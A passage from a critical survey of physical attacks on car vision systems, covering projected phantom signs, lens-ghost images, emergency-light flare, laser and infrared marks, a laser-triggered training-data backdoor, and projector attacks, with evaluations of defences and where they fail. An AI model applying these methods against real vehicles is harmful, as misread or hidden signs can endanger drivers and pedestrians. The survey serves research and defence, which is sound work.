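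A fifth network combines what the four extract and decides whether the sign is real. Dividing the work this way keeps the system from relying entirely on one obvious clue, such as brightness, that an attacker could learn to imitate.

GhostBusters, a committee of neural networks, caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a real sign, while a single network trained on the same task caught 97.6%. Phantoms fooled seven published sign detectors about 90% of the time on average without GhostBusters, and less than 1% of the time with it. The committee also resisted eight white-box attacks much better than its individual members did.

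The test set had 5,108 images of real and projected signs, so zero false alarms does not rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000. A fleet of cars passes millions of signs, and rejecting a real stop sign could be more dangerous than stopping for a fake one. The training and test images also came from the same two collections, one of real signs filmed on city streets at night and one of signs projected onto nine surfaces. The accuracy figure therefore provides little evidence about daytime driving or new surfaces, and none about projected pedestrians. The depth network is also inherently weak on signs, because a real sign is flat like a projected one.

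### Ghosts inside the lens

A phantom has to be projected onto a surface. *GhostImage*, by Man, Li and Gerdes, needs no surface because it forms the image inside the victim's camera. A projector aimed straight at the lens would have to stand in front of a stop sign to cover it with another image, so the attack uses stray reflections instead.

Most light entering a camera passes straight through the lens elements to the sensor, but a small part first bounces back and forth between the glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the sensor. It forms a faint patch there, called a ghost, in the shape of the camera's aperture. A lamp produces a ghost of one colour, while a projector sends out many beams of different colours, and when enough of them fall within one ghost, the ghost contains a small picture.

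The lens determines where that picture appears. Each ghost lies on the straight line through the light source's position in the image and the image's centre, and its distance from the centre is a fixed ratio of the source's distance. The attacker can't move the ghost without moving the source, and if the camera is on a moving car, both positions keep changing.

The ghost has limited resolution because it captures only a tiny part of the projector's beam. The beam spreads as the projector moves away, so doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels that enter the ghost to a quarter. In the laboratory, Man and colleagues used 32 by 32 pixels at one metre but only 2 by 2 at five.

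The researchers consider two attackers. A camera-aware attacker owns the same type of camera but doesn't know the recogniser. This attacker shrinks a picture of the desired sign to fit. The table gives this attacker's success against a recogniser for eight types of American road sign. "Digital" means they added the picture to the image file, and "camera" means they projected it into a real camera.

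| Distance | Pixels in the ghost | Creating, digital | Creating, camera | Altering, digital | Altering, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

A recogniser that gave the same answer to every picture would match the target in one case out of eight, or 12.5%. Compared with that baseline, the shrunken pictures had little or no effect at four metres and beyond. Altering an existing sign is generally harder than creating one because the real sign stays visible beneath the ghost and the two don't line up perfectly.

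A system-aware attacker also has the recogniser's weights and computes a pattern for the available resolution, using a model of how the projector and camera change its colours. In simulation, these creation attacks succeeded every time, even with 2 by 2 pixels. With the real camera, they succeeded every time at one metre and only a little less often farther away. Four coloured squares can't show an octagon or an arrow, so these long-distance patterns rely on knowledge of the recogniser instead of a familiar shape and aren't phantoms in the sense used above.

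The computed patterns came out bluish because the researchers' model predicted blue-tinted ghosts, but the recogniser still classified them as signs that are actually red or yellow. The school sign was a partial exception, as it was the hardest to turn other signs into. Man and colleagues attribute this to its colour and unusual outline, but the test changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered.

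The camera's automatic exposure helps the attacker. If $I$ is the light that the projector sends to the lens and $I_{\text{env}}$ the ambient light, the real scene's brightness in the image falls to a fraction

$$\gamma = \frac{I_{\text{env}}}{I + I_{\text{env}}}$$

of its earlier value, while the ghost dims less because more projected light also makes it stronger. In an invented case where the projector adds 2,000 lux, the scene falls to 67% of its brightness at dusk (4,000 lux) but only to 95% at noon (40,000 lux). The outdoor results fit this pattern. From four metres away, altering attacks succeeded in 51% of trials at dusk, 43% at night and none at noon. Changing "stop" into "yield" worked every time at dusk and at night.

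Success also depended on the camera. On a second camera model with a simpler lens, creation attacks succeeded in 75% of trials at one metre and 12.5% at four metres without recalibration. A recogniser that always gave the same answer would also produce the 12.5% rate.

All these rates are for recognition. Man and colleagues cropped the ghost from each image themselves and gave the crop to the recogniser. They show one example of the detector YOLOv3 finding a ghostly stop sign in a whole image, but they report no detection rate. They acknowledge that a detector might not select the region with the ghost, and suggest that an attacker could design the pattern to fool both the detector and the recogniser. The phantom tests on the Tesla and the Mobileye are stronger evidence about detection, because those systems had to find the sign as well as read it.

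### Emergency lights without an attacker

Bright light in a lens can also make a detector stop detecting an object, even when the light projects no image and nobody intends an attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, starting from 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white car with a blue and red light bar, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They ran four open-source detectors on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it dipped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

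The flashes appear to be the cause, because in a separate recording the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured in the lamp. The flashes scatter inside the lens and change the car's colours in the image. The effect depends on the lights. The detector Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence above 0.9 in 90% of frames with a blue light bar, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a red and blue one.

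Darkness made the effect stronger. In a series of phone recordings from daylight to night, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest scene and 0.59 in complete darkness. Three programs that track objects from frame to frame did not compensate for the dips in confidence.

Feldman and colleagues propose a remedy called Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from each frame, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night images with artificial flashes, runs on the cleaned frame. The original detector still runs on the untouched frame, and the system merges both sets of detections to keep everything the original finds. The table shows the average confidence for cars in YouTube footage of emergency vehicles, with each part of the remedy alone and with both together.

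| Detector | Original | Flare removal only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Flare removal alone didn't help any of the three detectors. For Faster R-CNN, nearly all of the gain came from retraining, while YOLOv3 needed both retraining and flare removal. With both, every YOLOv3 detection had a confidence above 0.5, compared with 51% before. These measures cover only cars that are actually present. A detector that had become more confident about everything would also score better, so the remedy needs a test for false detections. The flare-removal network was also trained partly on images from the same YouTube collection.

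### Tests on later systems

In the PaniCar experiment, Feldman and colleagues used a recent Tesla's camera but not its software. They caution that their findings may not explain the crashes, for which investigators have named driver distraction as a primary cause. In Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, the researchers say they don't know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested. The US road-safety regulator told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in some circumstances, which supports the general concern but not this particular mechanism.

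The phantom experiments tested complete commercial systems, but old ones. The reactions of a 2020 Tesla or a Mobileye 630 don't establish how current driver-assistance software would respond. Later work includes *PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, two phantom detectors from 2024 whose papers cite *Phantom of the ADAS*.

Feldman and colleagues also note that carmakers are moving towards camera-based systems without radar or ultrasonic sensors. These cars have fewer ways to detect that a projected pedestrian has no depth, although the Tesla braked for one even with the extra sensors.

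Wang and colleagues' weak results with printed patches on commercial cars don't settle the question either. Those patches had to transfer from a research model to an unknown one, whereas a phantom only has to look like something the car already recognises. A manufacturer could defend against phantom signs by checking signs against a map or by requiring them to stay in view for longer, but applying the longer requirement to people would also delay the car's response to a real pedestrian.

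## Laser light on traffic signs, visible and infrared

An attacker can adjust far less with a plain laser than with a projector. Even so, in *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021), Duan, Mao and colleagues found that one line of laser light across an object often changed the label a recogniser gave it.

The attacker wants the model to output any wrong label. The attack is black-box, but the attacker needs to see the model's confidence in the correct answer. They also need a photograph of the object roughly as it will appear in the victim's camera, because the search for a good line starts from it.

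### One line of light

Duan and colleagues describe the beam with five numbers, which they collect in a list $\theta$: its wavelength $\lambda$, which sets the colour, its angle $r$, its position $b$, its width $w$ and its intensity $\alpha$. The beam follows the line $y = \tan(r) \cdot x + b$ across the image. If $d$ is a pixel's distance from that line and $\tau(\lambda)$ is the wavelength converted into red, green and blue values, the light added to the pixel is

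$$l_\theta[x,y] = \begin{cases} \tau(\lambda) & d \le w/2 \\ \sqrt{w}\;\tau(\lambda)/d^2 & w/2 < d \le 5w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The altered image is the original image plus this layer, clipped at the maximum value. A beam 4 pixels wide has its full colour up to 2 pixels from the centre line, 12.5% of it at 4 pixels, 2% at 10 pixels and none beyond 20. Intensity doesn't appear in the formula, although the search adjusts it too.

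Adding the beam to the pixel values leaves out the effect of the surface it lands on. In the invented example from the first section, 200 units of green light raised the green value of red paint only from 3 to 9, but this formula would raise it to 203. The simulated beam therefore colours a red sign as easily as a white one, which overstates the attack's strength unless the real laser is bright enough to compensate.

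The search begins with random values for the five numbers. At each step the program moves one of them up or down by a random amount and keeps the change if the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It stops when the label changes or it runs out of steps. The search can get stuck at a beam that no small change improves, so the program restarts several times from new random values.

Duan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that the recogniser ResNet50 had labelled correctly. A simulated beam changed the label in 95.1% of cases, after 834 queries on average. For an indoor test, they photographed a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background, used the program to find a beam for each photograph and reproduced it with a real laser. All of these attacks succeeded, and the model's top three labels were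 similar for the simulated and the real beams. Outdoors, the success rate was 77.43%.

ResNet50 is a general recogniser that labels the main object in a picture. For a stop sign, the correct label is "street sign", and a label for any other everyday object counts as a successful attack. These results therefore don't show that a car's sign recogniser would mistake one sign for another, or that a detector would miss the sign.

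Duan and colleagues sort the wrong labels into two groups. In one, the beam's colour combines with the picture to form a new cue. A yellow beam turned a king snake into corn, which has a similar texture, a blue beam turned a loggerhead turtle into a jellyfish, and a red beam turned a radio into a space heater. In the other group, the beam itself looks like one of the model's classes, usually a light source such as a candle, and the model gives the beam more weight than the object. Both explanations are plausible, but every beam has both a colour and a shape, so examples like these can't show which one changed the label.

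### When the line moves

Because an attacker can't place a beam with pixel accuracy, Duan and colleagues repeated the search on shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the photograph. Each copy yields its own beam, and the beams together indicate a range of angles and positions that are likely to work. Expectation over transformation would instead optimize one beam to work on all the copies.

Sun, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Embodied Laser Attack*, argue that a single beam that works across viewpoints may not exist. The SLAP projection had 625 cells with three colour values each, so the optimisation could adjust 1,875 numbers to find a compromise between viewpoints. A laser line has only five adjustable numbers, which leaves little room for compromise if the best line for one viewpoint does nothing from another. Sun, Huang and Wei also warn that even a small error in the estimated position of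 the sign can drastically weaken an attack.

They tested this on simulated drives towards four traffic signs. A beam optimised over many random views fooled three recognisers it hadn't been optimised against in 0% to 46% of frames, with rates of 1%, 0% and 33% for the stop sign. The comparison is a little unfair because the optimisation used only a tenth of the training data that Sun and colleagues' own method used, but it supports their point that a fixed line works poorly when the car is moving.

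### Ten spots and a claim about daylight

One response is to replace the single line with a group of round spots, all on the target object, as in *Adversarial Laser Spot* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A genetic search, which imitates natural selection, chooses the spots' positions. It starts with many random arrangements. In each round, it scores them by the recogniser's confidence in the correct label, where lower is better, and replaces the worst tenth with copies of the best tenth. It then mixes arrangements and makes a few random changes. The search stops when the label changes.

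On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again with ResNet50, attacks with green spots succeeded in 87.7% of cases, red in 82.6%, blue in 78.7% and randomly coloured ones in 75.8%. The laser line succeeded more often but needed 834 queries, compared with 143 to 241 for the spots.

Hu and colleagues report inconsistent findings about colour. Their main results rank blue behind green and red, but they call blue the most effective colour in a second experiment, which varied the number of spots from 5 to 100. Blue spots transferred best to other models. Of the images with blue spots that fooled ResNet50, 65.4% also fooled the recogniser Inception-v3, compared with 31.5% of those with green spots.

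In the physical tests, Hu and colleagues projected ten green spots. Every indoor attack succeeded. Outdoors, the success rate on a stop sign was 80.56% from straight ahead, 77.78% from 30 degrees to the side and 41.67% from 45 degrees. They took 108 outdoor photographs, and these percentages fit 29, 28 and 15 successes out of 36 at each angle. They conclude that the spots are more robust than the laser line, which had scored 77.4%, but the head-on difference is only about one photograph out of 36.

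The transfer results raise another doubt. All 29 of the successful head-on photographs also fooled the recogniser DenseNet, whereas in simulation green spots transferred to DenseNet only 54.5% of the time. DenseNet may have misclassified the photographs for reasons unrelated to the laser, but this can't be checked because Hu and colleagues give no error rates for the same sign without spots.

They also claim that theirs is the only light-based physical attack that works in the daytime, and that earlier ones fail completely in good light. They didn't test the earlier attacks by day, and the claim is wrong as worded, because Nassi and colleagues' projected speed limits had already worked by day. The paper gives no light level for its own test. "Daytime" could mean anything from about 120 lux shortly before sunset to 18,000 lux on a sunny day, so it's unknown whether ten green spots would work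 in full sun. A laser does have an advantage over a projector, because it can concentrate its light and make a small area much brighter than its surroundings.

### Estimating what the car sees

Sun and colleagues address the alignment problem by changing the beam as the car moves. A fixed roadside camera films the approaching car, and a small neural network uses the four coordinates of the car's bounding box to predict how the sign looks from the car's position. For a round sign, it predicts the centre, two axes and tilt of an ellipse. The network is fast because it doesn't need to reconstruct the rest of the view. In the simulator, the average intersection over union of the predicted and actual sign areas was between 91% and 97%.

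A second network uses this prediction to set the slope, width and colour of the beam. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying settings and receiving a reward based on the result. The reward is highest when a setting quickly produces a wrong label. Otherwise the network loses points according to how confident three stand-in recognisers remain, and it also loses points for beams that are too wide. It starts each frame with the previous frame's settings.

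For comparison, Sun and colleagues also tested the laser line and the laser spots with light allowed only on the sign. The table shows the share of frames in which Inception-v3 misclassified the sign.

| Sign | Laser line | Laser spots | Embodied Laser Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 7% | 5% | 60% |
| Speed limit 60 | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| Speed limit 90 | 15% | 17% | 76% |
| Stop | 6% | 1% | 40% |

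Without the beam, the recognisers labelled every test frame correctly, so the beam must have caused these errors. Finding a line for the stop sign took about 14 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly 200 metres. The trained network responds in 0.13 seconds, in which the car travels less than two metres. Duan and colleagues advertise an attack "in a blink", but this describes the light and leaves out the time needed for the search beforehand.

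The fall from 95.1% to between 1% and 15% mixes the effect of displacement with other differences between the two studies. Duan and colleagues let the beam cross the whole picture and attacked a general recogniser on still photographs. Sun and colleagues changed the permitted area, the model and the images, and gave the attacker no feedback during the attack. Their own network had also trained against Inception-v3 as one of its stand-in models. On three recognisers that the network hadn't trained against, the Embodied Laser Attack succeeded in 16% to 73% of frames, with its lowest rates on stop signs (39%, 16% and 42%).

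The errors could be dangerous when they occur. The most common wrong label for the "30" sign was "70".

In what Sun and colleagues call their physical test, one person held a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera. The researchers then added a simulated laser beam to the video. The attack succeeded in 44% to 52% of frames in four daytime settings and in 68% at night. The videos include real camera movement, but the test doesn't show whether equipment could follow the calculated settings or how the sign would reflect a real laser.

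### Teaching a model to respond to laser light

The attacks above exploit weaknesses in models trained on clean data. *LASERGUIDER* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker creates the weakness in advance. The attacker publishes a set of traffic-sign images, a few of which carry a drawn laser spot and a false label. A developer who trains a recogniser on these images unknowingly teaches it to give that label whenever the spot, called the trigger, appears.

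At the roadside, this attacker only has to shine a laser of the right colour on the sign, with no need for queries, calculation or a photograph taken from the car's position. The hard part is getting a developer to use the poisoned data beforehand without noticing the false labels.

Xu and colleagues drew spots on 806 of 16,130 training images (5%) and labelled them "stop and yield". To test the backdoor, they shone a red, green or blue laser on real signs in Chinese cities, avoiding any text, and took 676 photographs. The recogniser, ResNet-34, classified 90.5% of the signs as "stop and yield" under red light, 93.2% under green and 95.3% under blue. The same model trained on clean data never gave a lit sign that label, so the poisoned data must have caused the effect. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer would have little reason to suspect an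 attack.

The success rates would probably be lower on new photographs, because Xu and colleagues tuned the size, opacity, position and brightness of the drawn spots on the same 676 photographs they used for the final result.

The position of the spots drawn on the training images affected the success rate most. When every spot was in the centre of its sign, the success rate stayed below 40%. Drawing the spots in random places taught the model to respond wherever the light fell. In the recogniser GoogLeNet, this change alone raised the success rate for green light from 48% to 84%. Poisoning the training data can therefore almost remove the problem of alignment, which is the main difficulty for a laser line.

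The red and green spots had the same shape, so the experiment also isolates the effect of colour. A model with a backdoor for red light assigned the attacker's label to 5% of signs with green light, and a model with a backdoor for green light assigned it to 2% of signs with red light. The backdoor depends strongly on colour, unlike the Mobileye's reading of speed-limit signs. Xu and colleagues could also make each colour trigger a different label. In a model with two backdoors, red light produced "stop and yield" in 80.3% of cases and green light produced a speed limit in 84.9%.

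The drawn spots, with settings chosen for ResNet-34, also worked on newer designs, with success rates of 83% to 97% on YOLOv8. YOLO models are usually used as detectors, but these rates measure recognition because Xu and colleagues had cropped their photographs to the sign.

They trace the remaining failures to two causes. An overexposed blue mark sometimes looked like the slanted arrow on the Chinese "motor vehicle lane" sign, so the model gave that label instead of the attacker's. In other photographs, the mark was too bright or too dim for the model to treat it as a trigger. The first kind of error counts as a failed attack, but the wrong label could still mislead a car.

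Existing defences did poorly. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that takes only a very small change to the image to produce, but a laser spot is larger than the stickers it was designed for, and 95% of the harmless labels looked more suspicious than the poisoned one. Two methods that search the training data for unusual examples missed at least 90% of the poisoned images. STRIP, which blends each new image with clean ones and checks whether the label stays suspiciously stable, missed 63% of laser-lit signs. Xu and colleagues also wrote a program to find and paint over marks with the laser's known colour and shape. Even with this program, the attack succeeded more than 48% of the time, and accuracy on normal signs fell by 14%.

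### Light that only the camera records

People nearby can see the spot from a visible laser but not from an infrared one. Image sensors respond to some infrared light, which most cameras block with a filter because it distorts colours. Some carmakers leave the filter out so the camera works better in the dark. They seldom disclose this, but *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju et al., 2024) cites earlier research reporting that the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack one.

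A pixel in a sensor measures how much light reaches it, but not the light's wavelength. Small red, green and blue filters over the pixels separate the visible colours, but they also let some infrared through. An infrared mark on a sign therefore appears purple, magenta or orange in the image, while the driver sees an ordinary sign.

In Sato and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants to cause any error, either a wrong label or a missed sign. The attacker knows that the target camera has no infrared filter and can study a similar camera, but doesn't know the target's exposure settings. The attacker can also query a similar model and see its confidence scores. The laser stays pointed at the sign, which is easier than aiming a beam into the lens of a moving car.

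The researchers first had to predict what the mark would look like. A sign's surface is slightly rough, so laser light scatters from it in many directions and the scattered waves interfere with one another. They form speckle, a random grain of bright and dark dots that is hard to calculate. Sato and colleagues measured it instead. They photographed the sign with and without the laser, averaged ten frames of each to reduce noise, and subtracted one from the other. In simplified notation, the simulated image is

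$$X_{\text{lit}}(u) = X_{\text{sign}}(u) + T_{D,P}(u - c)$$

where $u$ is a pixel, $c$ the centre of the mark and $T_{D,P}$ the measured difference for a round mark of diameter $D$ at laser power $P$. Because the difference comes from light that the sign has already reflected, it includes the effect of the paint, which Duan and colleagues' formula leaves out. A correction adjusts it for signs of another colour.

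Sato and colleagues couldn't measure every size and power of the mark, so they filled the gaps with a neural network designed to create the missing frames of slow-motion video. Averaging two measurements would have smoothed away the grain. A search then chose the mark's position, size and power, averaging over noise and changes in brightness and viewing angle. For one recogniser reading stop signs, this kind of interpolation raised the success rate from 20% to 100%, but in the other three tests the rate was already 90% or 100% without it. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether it is essential, as Sato and colleagues believe.

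### Detectors and recognisers under infrared light

Some cars use a single detector to find and name traffic signs, while others use a detector to find them and a separate recogniser to name them. Sato and colleagues tested models from both arrangements. For the second, they cropped the signs by hand and tested only the recogniser.

Indoors, at 100 lux, the optimised marks had a 100% success rate against every detector and recogniser. Success against detectors usually meant hiding the sign completely, while success against recognisers meant altering its label.

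Randomly placed marks show how much of this success was due to the optimisation. On stop signs, they never fooled three of the four models and fooled the fourth in 20% of trials. On speed-limit signs, they fooled the four models in 10%, 60%, 64% and 100% of trials, though the model fooled every time was a detector that had performed poorly even on ordinary images. Speed-limit signs are apparently so easy to disrupt that the mark's position often hardly matters. Sato and colleagues attribute the difference between the signs to colour, because the mark stands out more on white than on red. The signs also differ in shape and content, so the comparison doesn't prove that colour is the cause.

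The stop-sign results against detectors depended heavily on distance. The researchers optimised each mark for a camera 6 metres away, then moved the camera.

| Detector | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

YOLOv3 missed the stop sign only at the distance for which the mark had been computed. A mark made for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv3 in only 20% of trials, whereas one made for YOLOv3 fooled Faster R-CNN every time. Sato and colleagues suggest that the YOLO models are more resistant because they find and label objects in one step and can use the whole image. They also point out that this YOLOv3 could recognize only one kind of traffic sign, so it could not mistake the stop sign for another.

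The SLAP results make the first explanation doubtful, because YOLOv3 was much easier to fool than Mask-RCNN, which proposes regions first, as Faster R-CNN does. In addition, a YOLOv5 model trained on road signs missed the speed-limit sign at all four distances. The training data and the type of sign seem to matter at least as much as the detector's design.

Transfer between recognisers also depended on the sign. Marks computed for one recogniser on a speed-limit sign fooled three others every time. On the stop sign, only one of the six combinations worked, but it worked in every trial.

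Marks optimised at 100 lux worked on the speed-limit sign at every light level up to 300 lux, but their success on the stop sign dropped sharply above 230 lux. Moving the camera sideways weakened the attack more than moving it backwards, because speckle changes with the viewing angle.

Outdoors, Sato and colleagues drove a car carrying the camera towards each sign from 12 metres away. The average light was 120 lux at night and 982 lux by day. The table shows the share of frames that each recogniser misread at 5, 8 and 13 kilometres an hour. GTSRB is the German dataset mentioned earlier, and ARTS and LISA are American.

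| Sign and training data | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, ARTS | 100%, 100%, 100% | 98%, 100%, 91% |
| Stop, GTSRB | 99%, 92%, 85% | 85%, 88%, 80% |
| Speed limit, ARTS | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Speed limit, LISA | 99%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

These are strong results for a moving camera, although the car was slow and the signs were again cropped by hand. Sato and colleagues also report a 100% success rate against one detector in these drives. Their daytime rates are a better guide than Hu and colleagues' claim because the light level is reported, but 982 lux is only about a twentieth of the light level on a sunny day. Sato and colleagues also moved the laser closer to the sign for the daytime tests, and they don't expect the attack to work in strong sunshine without a much more powerful laser.

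The attacker has little control over which wrong label the recogniser gives, and so can't rely on this method to turn "30" into "70", even where it causes an error in every frame. At night, the recogniser trained on ARTS misclassified every frame of the speed-limit sign, but never as the sign that the simulation had predicted. The predictions also failed for this sign on two of the four cameras tested indoors, because each camera records infrared in a different colour.

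### A certificate for the wrong label

Sato and colleagues then tried PatchCleanser, a defence against stickers and other small patches. It covers parts of the image with two masks and certifies the recogniser's label if that label is the same for every pair of mask positions. If a patch caused an error, some mask should cover the patch, and the recogniser should then give the true label.

This relies on the recogniser naming the object correctly with a piece missing, which it usually can for a dog or a car. On a traffic sign, the missing piece may be the only part that distinguishes it from another sign. Hiding the left side of the 3 in "35" can make it look like "85". In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, the recogniser labelled all 36 masked copies of a stop sign "yield", so PatchCleanser certified the sign as "yield".

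They tested simulated marks about 10 pixels across, with a mask made for patches of 9 pixels and another made for 12.

| Images and mask | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs, 9 pixels | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| Ordinary signs, 12 pixels | 95% | 66% | 29% |
| Lit signs, 9 pixels | 29% | 4% | 54% |
| Lit signs, 12 pixels | 29% | 4% | 71% |

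PatchCleanser wrongly certifies 13% of cases with ordinary signs and 54% with lit ones. The paper's headline figure of at least 33.5% is the average of the two, so it understates the failure rate under attack. The smaller mask couldn't have covered the whole laser mark, but the larger one did even worse because it hid more of the sign. In one test the mark was too small to fool the recogniser, which labelled every lit stop sign correctly on its own but none correctly with PatchCleanser.

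The researchers' alternative relies on the light's physical properties. Speckle has a narrow range of false colours, and its brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, whereas a sign is mostly even. Their program selects pixels in the colours that infrared produces on that camera, searching only the region a detector has marked as a sign. It then separates fine detail from smooth areas and raises an alarm if more than 1% of the region shows such detail.

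The program caught 96% of the attacks by day, with false alarms on 2.7% of ordinary signs. It caught 92% at night, with 6.7% false alarms. The paper's introduction reports the daytime 96% with the night-time 6.7%, although they come from different tests. Each rate is based on 75 images, so the daytime false alarms amount to two images. All the images came from one camera, for which the researchers had measured the colours beforehand.

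The program also depends on a detector finding the sign first. It can warn about a sign with a wrong label, but if the infrared mark makes the detector miss the sign, the program has no region to check. Sato and colleagues tested it only on detected signs. An infrared filter would protect both detectors and recognisers from this attack, but it would also remove the night vision for which carmakers left it out.

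## Projections that must work from many camera positions

A laser line often fails once it shifts on the sign. A fixed projector aimed at a still object avoids that problem, because each projector pixel keeps lighting the same point on the surface wherever the camera goes. But the camera's image still changes, and a pattern computed for one camera position may not work from another. Several research teams have studied this problem by projecting patterns, mostly onto household objects. They attack recognisers that label a whole photograph, usually with white-box access.

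### From projector pixel to camera pixel

To compute a pattern, the attacker has to predict where each projector pixel will appear in the camera's image and what colour it will have there. Gnanasambandam and colleagues predict the colour with a separate equation for each pixel $x$:

$$g(x) = V^{(x)}\,\mathcal{M}(f(x)) + b^{(x)}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the recorded colour, $f(x)$ is the colour sent to the projector, $\mathcal{M}$ converts it into the brightness the projector actually emits, and $b^{(x)}$ is the contribution of ambient light. The nine entries of the matrix $V^{(x)}$ give the effect of each projected colour on each of the camera's three channels at that point. The researchers estimate all of this from six photographs of the scene.

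Fitting each point separately made a recogniser give a real book 10 of 15 incorrect target labels. An earlier method, which applies one colour correction to the whole scene, succeeded with 3.

In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling replace the equation with a neural network, PCNet, which they train on 500 pairs of projected and photographed images for each scene. One part of PCNet bends the projector's image to line up with the camera's view, and another predicts the colours. A mask marks places the projector can't reach, such as the shadow behind an object.

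The experiments covered 13 scenes, with ten wrong labels for each. From the camera position used for training, projections of medium strength produced the chosen label in 68% to 92% of attempts, depending on the recogniser. A comparison method, which altered the photograph digitally and then searched for a projection to match it, succeeded in only 20% to 41% of attempts at similar visibility, partly because it called for light in the shadows.

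Both models describe a single camera position. When the camera moves, each point on the object lands on a different pixel, so the attacker can no longer predict the image. A glossy surface may reflect the projector's light differently toward the new position, and a pattern that exploits a weakness in one photograph may not work in the next.

Light on the background also shifts relative to the object in the image when the camera moves. Suppose a toy 20 centimetres wide stands 30 centimetres in front of a wall, and the projector lights a spot on the wall 15 centimetres to the right of the toy's centre. A camera 1.5 metres in front of the toy records the spot beside the toy. If the camera moves 30 degrees to the left around the toy, the toy hides the spot.

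### One pattern for three recognisers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, set out to make one projection that fools three recognisers and tolerates camera movement. To cover several recognisers, they add up the models' scores. If $z_y^{(k)}$ is the raw score that recogniser $k$ gives to the true label $y$ in the simulated photograph $\hat I$, and $\omega_k$ is that recogniser's weight, an untargeted attack lowers

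$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \omega_k\, z_y^{(k)}(\hat I)$$

Targeted attacks are more fragile because the real photograph always differs a little from the simulated one. A pattern meant to turn a teddy bear into a rooster may produce "hen" instead. Li and colleagues therefore divide the raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With only two possible labels and $T = 1$, the target label reaches a probability of 0.9 when its score leads by 2.2 points. With $T = 4$, the lead has to be 8.8 points. A higher temperature therefore pushes the pattern further past the point where the label changes, which leaves a margin for errors in the simulation.

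As in SPAA, each step of the program either strengthens the attack or makes the change to the image less visible. It strengthens the attack if the simulated attack's confidence is too low or the change is still below a set limit. Otherwise, it makes the change less visible.

To cope with camera movement, Li and colleagues keep most of the projected pattern on the object. They use Grad-CAM++ to map the parts of a photograph that most influenced a recogniser's label, which usually belong to the object. The program multiplies every adjustment to the pattern by this map, so little of the pattern falls on the background. The optimisation still considers only the one camera position that PCNet simulates, so the method depends on the camera's position, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

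The experiment tested ten objects, each with seven camera settings: the original position, 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and two other zoom levels. The table gives the untargeted success rate over all settings and the three recognisers, averaged over four limits on visibility. $\Delta E$ measures how different two colours look to people, and a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable.

| Method | Success | Colour change ($\Delta E$) |
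|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 65% | 2.3 to 4.6 |
| CAPAA without attention map | 82% | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| CAPAA for one recogniser at a time | 62% | 2.1 to 3.9 |
| CAPAA | 82% | 2.1 to 3.8 |

The attention map made the projections less visible but did not raise the average success rate. At the tightest limit, CAPAA succeeded slightly more often with the map than without it (75% against 72%), and with a smaller colour change. At the loosest limits, the two versions did about equally well for the same $\Delta E$. These figures are weak evidence that the map makes the attack robust to camera movement.

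The comparison with SPAA is also less favourable to CAPAA than it looks. SPAA computes three patterns, one for each recogniser. Li and colleagues' scoring formula counts every pattern against every recogniser, although they write that they evaluated SPAA on one recogniser at a time, which would give it an advantage. The detailed results fit the formula. One SPAA success rate, 68.73%, equals 433 successes out of 630 trials (three patterns × three recognisers × 70 combinations of object and camera setting). Testing each pattern on only one recogniser would give 210 trials, and no whole number of successes out of 210 gives that rate. Two thirds of the SPAA trials therefore apparently tested cross-model transfer, which would explain much of the 17-point gap.

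An additional test with a teddy bear shows the effect of camera position more clearly. Over four recognisers, CAPAA succeeded in 94% of trials from the original position but 49% over several positions. SPAA's success rate fell from 36% to 15%. Against a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches, CAPAA's rate fell from 75% to 15%. The CAPAA averages are consistent with 15 successes out of 16 and 39 out of 80, so they are rough, but the drop is large.

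CAPAA's patterns also did much worse against four recognisers that were not used to optimise them. Success rates ranged from 29% to 58%, only two to four percentage points above SPAA's.

### Simulating 18 viewpoints

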